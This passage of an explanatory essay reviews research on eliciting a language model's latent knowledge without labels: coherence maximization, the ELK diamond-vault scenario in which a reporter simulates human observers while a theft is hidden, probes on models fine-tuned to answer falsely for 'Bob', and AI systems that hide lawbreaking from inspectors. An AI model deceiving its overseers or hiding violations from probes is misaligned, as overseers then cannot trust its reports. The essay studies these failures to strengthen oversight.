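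The second theorem also applies only to extremely unlikely outcomes. For answers that take 100 bits to describe, δ would have to be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and a more general one, that a method can have the best lower bound without having the best accuracy. They have not compared coherence with other ways to keep a model from overfitting its labeled examples.

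Methods such as internal coherence maximization do not use a separate set of labeled questions. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that optimizing coherence alone can still match their labeled procedure, because the pretrained model has already learned correct answers from its corpus. Their argument requires the number of new questions to be in proportion to the number of relevant training examples, and it relies on two unproved approximations.

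### Debate and bootstrapping as searches for coherence

Trying every possible set of answers would take too long, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard technique. A program picks a question, has the model answer it again given the current answers to all the others, and repeats. Over many rounds, sets with high joint probability come up more often than others, and a setting called β controls how much more often. Majority-vote rewards, by contrast, compare answers to only one question at a time.

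On this account, a debate between two copies of a model is Gibbs sampling with two questions: why a claim is right and why it is wrong. Each copy revises its argument after reading the other's. In the long run, this favors pairs in which each argument already addresses the other well. But every such pair contains an argument for the false side, so a judge can't use the pair's coherence to decide which side to believe.

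Qiu and colleagues also analyze a simple form of bootstrapping in which the model answers questions in order and keeps all its earlier answers in the prompt. When β is 1, this method draws complete sets of answers with exactly the probabilities the model gives them, so it favors coherent answers no more than the model already does. At higher values of β, where Gibbs sampling concentrates on the most coherent sets, bootstrapping matches Gibbs sampling less reliably.

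### Coherence against a model judge

In their main test of coherence as a sign of truth, Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for both honest and "incorrect but convincing" solutions to small groups of related problems from HARDMath, a collection of advanced applied mathematics problems. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then scored both kinds. The deceptive solutions did better when the score was the total probability the weak model gave to each solution alone, but the honest ones did better when it was the amount by which the solutions in a group made one another more probable.

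The second score is the logarithm of the Shogenji measure. Qiu and colleagues define coherence as the sum of the two scores, so the experiment is more direct evidence for mutual support as a sign of honesty than for their own measure. The first score is also a weak form of judging, since nobody asked the model whether a solution was correct.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive solution has to avoid truths that would expose it, so it fits badly with solutions to related problems. They also write that optimizing for joint plausibility across many contexts "is equivalent to actually being truthful." The experiment doesn't establish this equivalence. If GPT-5 invented a separate mistake for each problem, we should expect low coherence, just as Krestnikov's random errors were hard to predict. A deceiver who used one false theorem throughout a group of problems might have done much better.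 The researchers acknowledge that the result may not extend to naturally occurring or adversarially trained deception.

Another experiment used coherence to improve answers. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model used its own solutions as examples over 40 rounds of Gibbs sampling on 100 GSM8K problems. Its accuracy on problems outside that set rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% with different prompts and scoring, so the procedure may only have recovered an ability that the initial prompt did not bring out.

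Qiu and colleagues also compared types of pretrained and further-trained models as measures of coherence. They checked how well coherence predicted the rankings of eight chatbots on LMArena, a site where people vote on responses. Larger pretrained models gave better predictions than smaller ones, but larger models trained to chat gave worse ones. The rankings reflect which responses people like, not necessarily which are true, and eight chatbots are too few to support firm conclusions.

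### Too much coherence

In early runs of the GSM8K experiment, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern with high coherence and low accuracy. To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues drew half of the new answers from the original prompt instead of the updated one. Long runs could also produce text that people found unnatural, even when it scored well on automatic tests.

In a separate experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job, and revised its answers over 2,048 rounds. The emotional answers kept their style, and the scientific ones came to resemble them, even though scientific answers were the majority at the start. When asked about photosynthesis, the model eventually wrote of "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming."

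Qiu and colleagues describe this example as lightly cherry-picked, and it measures style instead of accuracy. They recommend stopping early, using fewer questions or lowering β to limit such effects. However, choosing the right setting requires measuring accuracy, which again requires labels.

### Whether the supervision is already in the model

According to Qiu and colleagues, these methods can do without new labels because the supervision is already in the pretrained model. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, provide some of the best evidence for this, although their subject is opinion. They used internal coherence maximization to predict how people in 13 countries and three American political groups would answer survey questions. The method labeled some questions for each group, and a Llama model then used them as examples to predict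 that group's other answers:

| Examples in the prompt | Countries | American political groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the method | 71.7% | 81.9% |
| Real survey answers | 71.2% | 81.0% |

Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent did about eight percentage points worse on both surveys. So the pretrained model contained the information, and the search could extract it. But the search recovered whichever viewpoint the prompt described, finding one coherent set of opinions for Democrats and another for Republicans, who disagree about many of the same questions. Asking for true answers can work in the same way only if the model distinguishes the truth from what some group of people believes, and the search finds that distinction. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that related methods, when asked which political statements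 were accurate, often sorted them by political leaning instead.

The method did worst on Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. Mahbub and colleagues suspect this is because pretraining data represent some populations poorly. For each of these countries, they added four real survey answers to the questions on which the method was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by about 33 percentage points to 70%, compared with only 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. In all three countries, the labels became less coherent as accuracy rose, so the search had originally found opinions that fit together better but described the people less accurately.

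Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a search for coherence could settle on a conspiracy theory. They reply that most such theories contradict the pretraining data, which makes them improbable from the start. This reply is reasonable where the corpus contains plenty of accurate writing on the subject. They also say that, for the search to succeed, the true set of answers must have a shorter description than an average set drawn from the model.

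That condition is too weak to ensure that the search finds the truth. Suppose a model gives the true set of answers a probability of 0.2, a popular myth 0.3, and 50 other sets 0.01 each. The true set takes 2.3 bits to describe, well below the average of 4.3, so it meets the condition. But the myth takes only 1.7 bits, so a search for the most coherent set would choose it.

The leaked labels make the method's TruthfulQA score hard to interpret as evidence that it can resist popular myths. Bootstrapping without the consistency rule also improved on that test, so the models could separate many of the myths from the truth. But people have already recognized these myths as false and often corrected them in writing, so a model can learn both the myth and the correction from its corpus. It would have much less evidence against a falsehood that nobody had yet corrected.

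Labels can make up for a misleading corpus, and the formula of Qiu and colleagues lets us estimate how many are needed. Their labeled procedure scores each set of answers by its accuracy on the labeled questions minus the error limit from the first theorem, then chooses the set with the highest score. Suppose the truth takes 200 bits to describe, while a myth takes 100 bits and is right about 80% of the questions. With δ at 0.05, the procedure chooses the myth until it has about 420 labeled questions. The more strongly the corpus favors the myth, the more labels the procedure needs to choose the truth. If the myth is wrong only about questions that nobody can label, no number of labels would be enough.

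## Truth, or what people would believe: eliciting latent knowledge

A model may have learned the answers to some questions that nobody can label. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system picks plans whose videos they like.

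Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a video can hide what happened. Under one plan, a thief might take the diamond and leave a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the screen and the theft in some form. This is latent knowledge, meaning what a model represents internally about the world, whether or not its output expresses it. The problem is how to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

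### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious approach is easy-to-hard generalization, which means training a model on easy questions with reliable answers and hoping it also answers hard ones correctly. Here, developers could train the reporter on simple plans that people fully understand. But at least two different reporters would do well on those plans: a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video.

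| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a fake picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

If people can label only the first two cases, both reporters are equally likely to get a perfect training score, so the developers can't tell from a perfect score which one they have. Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator a higher score than the direct translator. If the people who watch the videos mislabel 2% of the training cases, the direct translator will match 98% of the labels and the human simulator will match all of them.

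Better labels would help up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the videos from inside knowledge. Suppose a person could tamper with the camera through any of 100 software flaws, and the operator uses one that the observers don't think of. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some labels wrong, but one that simulates an observer thorough enough to check for all 100 flaws would still get them right. It would fail only when the system used a trick that no person understands. Christiano and colleagues consider giving the people AI assistants as well, but the same difficulty returns at a higher level of human understanding.

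### Penalties for complexity and inconsistency

Since both reporters can give the same answers in training, Christiano and colleagues look for other differences between them, such as complexity. A direct translator needs to specify only how the predictor represents things like the diamond's location, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Penalizing complexity might therefore favor the direct translator.

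A complexity penalty may fail as predictors grow, because the direct translator may have to grow with them, while the human simulator's complexity depends on the human picture of the world, which stays the same size. If a predictor tracks individual atoms, it could take a long definition to say which arrangements of them count as a diamond in a vault. Suppose a human simulator takes a million bits to describe, while a direct translator takes 10,000 bits for a small predictor and five million for a large one. The penalty would then select the direct translator for the small predictor and the human simulator for the large one, where people need more help. A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness, but is more promising because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

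Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Two thefts might be nearly identical except that the fake screen has a visible tear in only one. A human simulator would report only that theft, and someone who compared the two answers might become suspicious.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, later received 197 proposals in a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that develops this idea. In a series of thefts, the screen might take one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator would report all ten thefts, but a human simulator would report the first nine and then switch abruptly to the answer that the diamond was safe. Training could penalize large changes in the answer when the world has changed only slightly.

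However, the training program would have to use the predictor's activations to judge how small a change is. If the predictor stored its knowledge as something like sentences, adding "not" would change the activations only slightly but greatly change the world they describe, so a truthful reporter's answers would also change sharply.

Christiano and colleagues raise a more general objection. Once training rewards consistency, a bad reporter can work out which answers would look consistent to a person who checked all of them, instead of imitating a person who judges each video separately. It could do this by simulating someone with a settled picture of the world, perhaps someone who assumes that the diamond never leaves and that every oddity has an innocent explanation. They suspect that some false but consistent story always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth.

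Keeping up such a story might still take a lot of computation, especially if the program chose at random which situations to compare. Truthful answers could then take the least computation to keep consistent, so a penalty on computation would favor them. Christiano and colleagues think a bad reporter could sometimes find a story that takes little computation, but they describe their argument for this as far from watertight.

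The checks can also penalize true answers, because they depend on what people expect. Suppose people wrongly believe that the alarm always sounds when the vault opens. A direct translator that reports an open vault and a silent alarm will look inconsistent to them, while a human simulator will never give that pair of answers.

Some contestants proposed training many reporters and selecting those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center replies that this helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and that if training favors human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favor them further. If nine reporters out of ten simulate the same observer, the truthful one will be the outlier, because the other nine will agree on what that observer would believe.

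### Reasons for hope

These objections concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can construct one plausible case in which it fails, and even by that standard Christiano put the chance that a solution exists at about 50%. Real models may be easier to deal with. If a model represents truth along a single direction in its activations, a truthful reporter could be much simpler than one that has to simulate a person.

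A superhuman model's knowledge might also satisfy constraints that human belief does not. On a question that no person can answer, a simulated person should give "true" a probability of about 0.5, while the probability based on the model's own knowledge might be 0.99 or 0.01. A search without labels could then favor the feature whose probabilities stay near 0 or 1 on such questions. But this would not help with the diamond, because a person who sees it on the video is confident that it is there. The search could also pick out the model's representation of what some overconfident group believes.

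Another hope is that few features are both consistent and salient. Contrast-consistent search could in theory find any yes-or-no feature, but a real model may represent only a few strongly. If a search found 1,000 candidates, ten labeled questions could be enough to choose among them if each ruled out half of those remaining. However, a question can rule out the human simulator only if people watching would get it wrong and someone else knows the answer. The operator who set up a deception could provide a few such questions.

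### When another feature stands out more

If truth is usually the most salient candidate, these difficulties may seldom matter in practice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their unsupervised methods included contrast-consistent search, the top principal component and bootstrapping, which they used instead of searching for mutually predictable labels because it takes less compute. Their easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

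In one experiment, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K mathematics problem. The researchers then added a sentence saying a professor had given a particular answer, chosen at random from the two solutions. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy most because it was the most salient to the model.

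Some of that loss may have been reasonable, because a professor's answer is usually decent evidence and nothing in the prompt indicated that this professor was right only half the time.

The results of a test with political statements are harder to explain away. The statements came from a fact-checking website and had uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all of them still did, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many principal components. When the researchers asked which online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness.

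Canavan and colleagues gave some of the probes help they would not have in real use. They used correct labels to decide which side of an unsupervised probe meant "true," and they chose the layer on which contrast-consistent search did best with the unmodified mathematics problems.

### Unbalanced and unanswerable questions

Someone who collects examples without knowing the answers cannot make sure that half of them are true. Contrast-consistent search may be especially vulnerable to an imbalance, because it subtracts the average activation for each answer before it fits a probe. If every claim in the training set is false, every "yes" text is false and every "no" text is true, so the subtraction should remove information about truth along with information about the last word.

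Yet when the training set contained only wrong mathematical solutions, contrast-consistent search and the top principal component did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. When it contained only correct solutions, they did much worse, as the researchers had expected. The reason for this difference is unclear, so a developer could not rely on the methods' success with wrong solutions.

The methods also had trouble with a more practical task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from attempts to install malware. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no method that used the training set scored above 0.75 when 99% or 100% of the sequences in it were safe. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use that set and so was unaffected by the imbalance, scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Contrast-consistent search could reach 0.75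 on the smaller model with balanced data.

These scores may partly reflect how the researchers obtained the data. A weaker model wrote at least one of the ten commands in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious sequences. A probe could therefore do better than chance by detecting that model's commands.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with political claims about what the law should be. They wanted the methods to give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the political claims, which have no objectively correct label. To measure this, they compared how widely the scores varied:

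relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores

Here "all the scores" means an equal mix of mathematics and political scores. Relative confidence is 100% if the mathematics scores are spread out and every political claim gets a score in the middle, and 50% if the two kinds of score have the same distribution. Some methods scored over 0.8 at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. Bootstrapping, for example, did well on the mathematics but also gave confident scores to the political claims. Contrast-consistent search tended to separate the mathematics from the politics instead of true claims from false ones. The researchers acknowledge that the artificial mixture may have encouraged this.

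The result counts against using confidence to recognize superhuman knowledge. That would require a method to be unsure when there is no correct answer, and these methods were about as confident then as when there was one.

### What the repairs achieved

One possible repair is to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some track truth. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or principal components. In one version, they reversed any probe that disagreed with the current ensemble on most examples. In another, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the labeled number comparisons.

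Only the ensembles of principal components resisted political leaning in the test of factual accuracy. But on the mixture of mathematics and politics, one such ensemble, weighted by the number comparisons, ranked the mathematical solutions less well. Reversing probes to match the majority is also risky, since the majority may be tracking the wrong feature.

The researchers also trained a single probe to be consistent on the hard questions and correct on the easy ones. This should exclude features that are consistent on the hard questions but unrelated to truth on the easy ones. The training could not exclude a human simulator, which also gets the easy questions right. In the experiments, the ensembles and the mixed training sometimes helped, but neither did so reliably.

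Cluster normalization helped contrast-consistent search when Alice gave an opinion on film reviews, but it made no appreciable difference when the professor gave an opinion on mathematics. A fix for one distraction may therefore fail against a very similar one.

### Models trained to answer falsely

The tests described so far leave open whether a probe can recover the truth when a model has learned to say something else. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained the name Bob. The wrong answers were coherent because they followed a rule. In Bob's arithmetic, the first digit of every sum is one too high, so 23 + 45 equals 78. In Bob's geography, a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is east,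 so Sydney counts as northern and New York as southern.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. Alice's questions don't determine what such a probe should learn, because for them the correct answer is also the answer the model will give. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, probes trained to follow Bob scored 0.53 at identifying the truth on his hard questions, while probes trained on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87 on hers. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of this gap each method closed:

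| Method | Training questions | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with labels on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All of Alice's and Bob's | 15% |
| Top principal component | All of Alice's and Bob's | 36% |

The first three rows are encouraging because they show that the models still represented the truth when they were about to output something false, and that probes could find it on harder questions than any in their training data. The last two rows show that unsupervised methods did worse when their training data included questions nobody can label, even though the researchers used correct answers to decide which side of the probe meant "true." This is a problem because the supposed advantage of these methods is that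 they can train on such questions.

Unsupervised probes were also more sensitive to wording. When Mallen and colleagues phrased the questions for Mistral 7B in ten or more ways, the share of the gap closed by contrast-consistent search fell from 67% to about zero, while the share closed by the best method with labels fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness brought contrast-consistent search back to 52%.

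In middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions usually still tracked the truth when the name changed to Bob, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's false output. This difference between layers may help explain why a labeled probe failed so badly in the later experiment with allies and rivals.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's output was untrustworthy without working out the right answer. Their program learned the normal pattern of probe scores across layers from Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. With the best probes, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of 0.95. Since every false answer came with Bob's name, the program may have been partly detecting the name. But its scores were mostly lower on the three datasets where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, so it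 was probably responding to the false answers too.

Unlike the diamond's guardian, these models were fine-tuned to give correct answers for Alice as well as wrong ones for Bob, so it was useful for them to keep representing the truth in a form close to the question. Bob's rules are also much simpler than a person's whole picture of the world. The experiments show that a probe can separate truth from a model's output, but they don't test whether it can separate truth from what well-informed people would believe.

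### Failures that nobody would notice

Researchers could measure all these failures because they had the answers. Even the questions Mallen and colleagues called "hard", the hardest quarter of a dataset, had known answers. *MechELK* (2026), which uses quirky models as one of its benchmarks, adds a measure of how often a method reports hidden knowledge that the model doesn't have, but using this measure also requires knowing what the model knows.

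In real use, a bad probe could look like a good one. The probes that sorted political statements by leaning could have a low consistency loss and give confident answers, and several methods would agree if they found the same feature. Testing the probes on ordinary mathematics problems would make them look even better, because those problems contain no competing feature stronger than truth.

Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If a probe tracks what a human inspector would conclude, it will detect nothing wrong when a system hides its lawbreaking well. A truthful probe would give the same result for a system that obeys the law, so developers can't tell from a clean result alone whether the system is obeying the law or hiding a violation.

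The researchers recommend testing methods on data that contain the difficulties expected in use, but warn that real tasks may have others. Developers could also plant violations that only a few people know about. A probe that found all of them would not be simulating an ordinary inspector, but it could be simulating a very good one, and it might still miss a violation that no inspector would understand.
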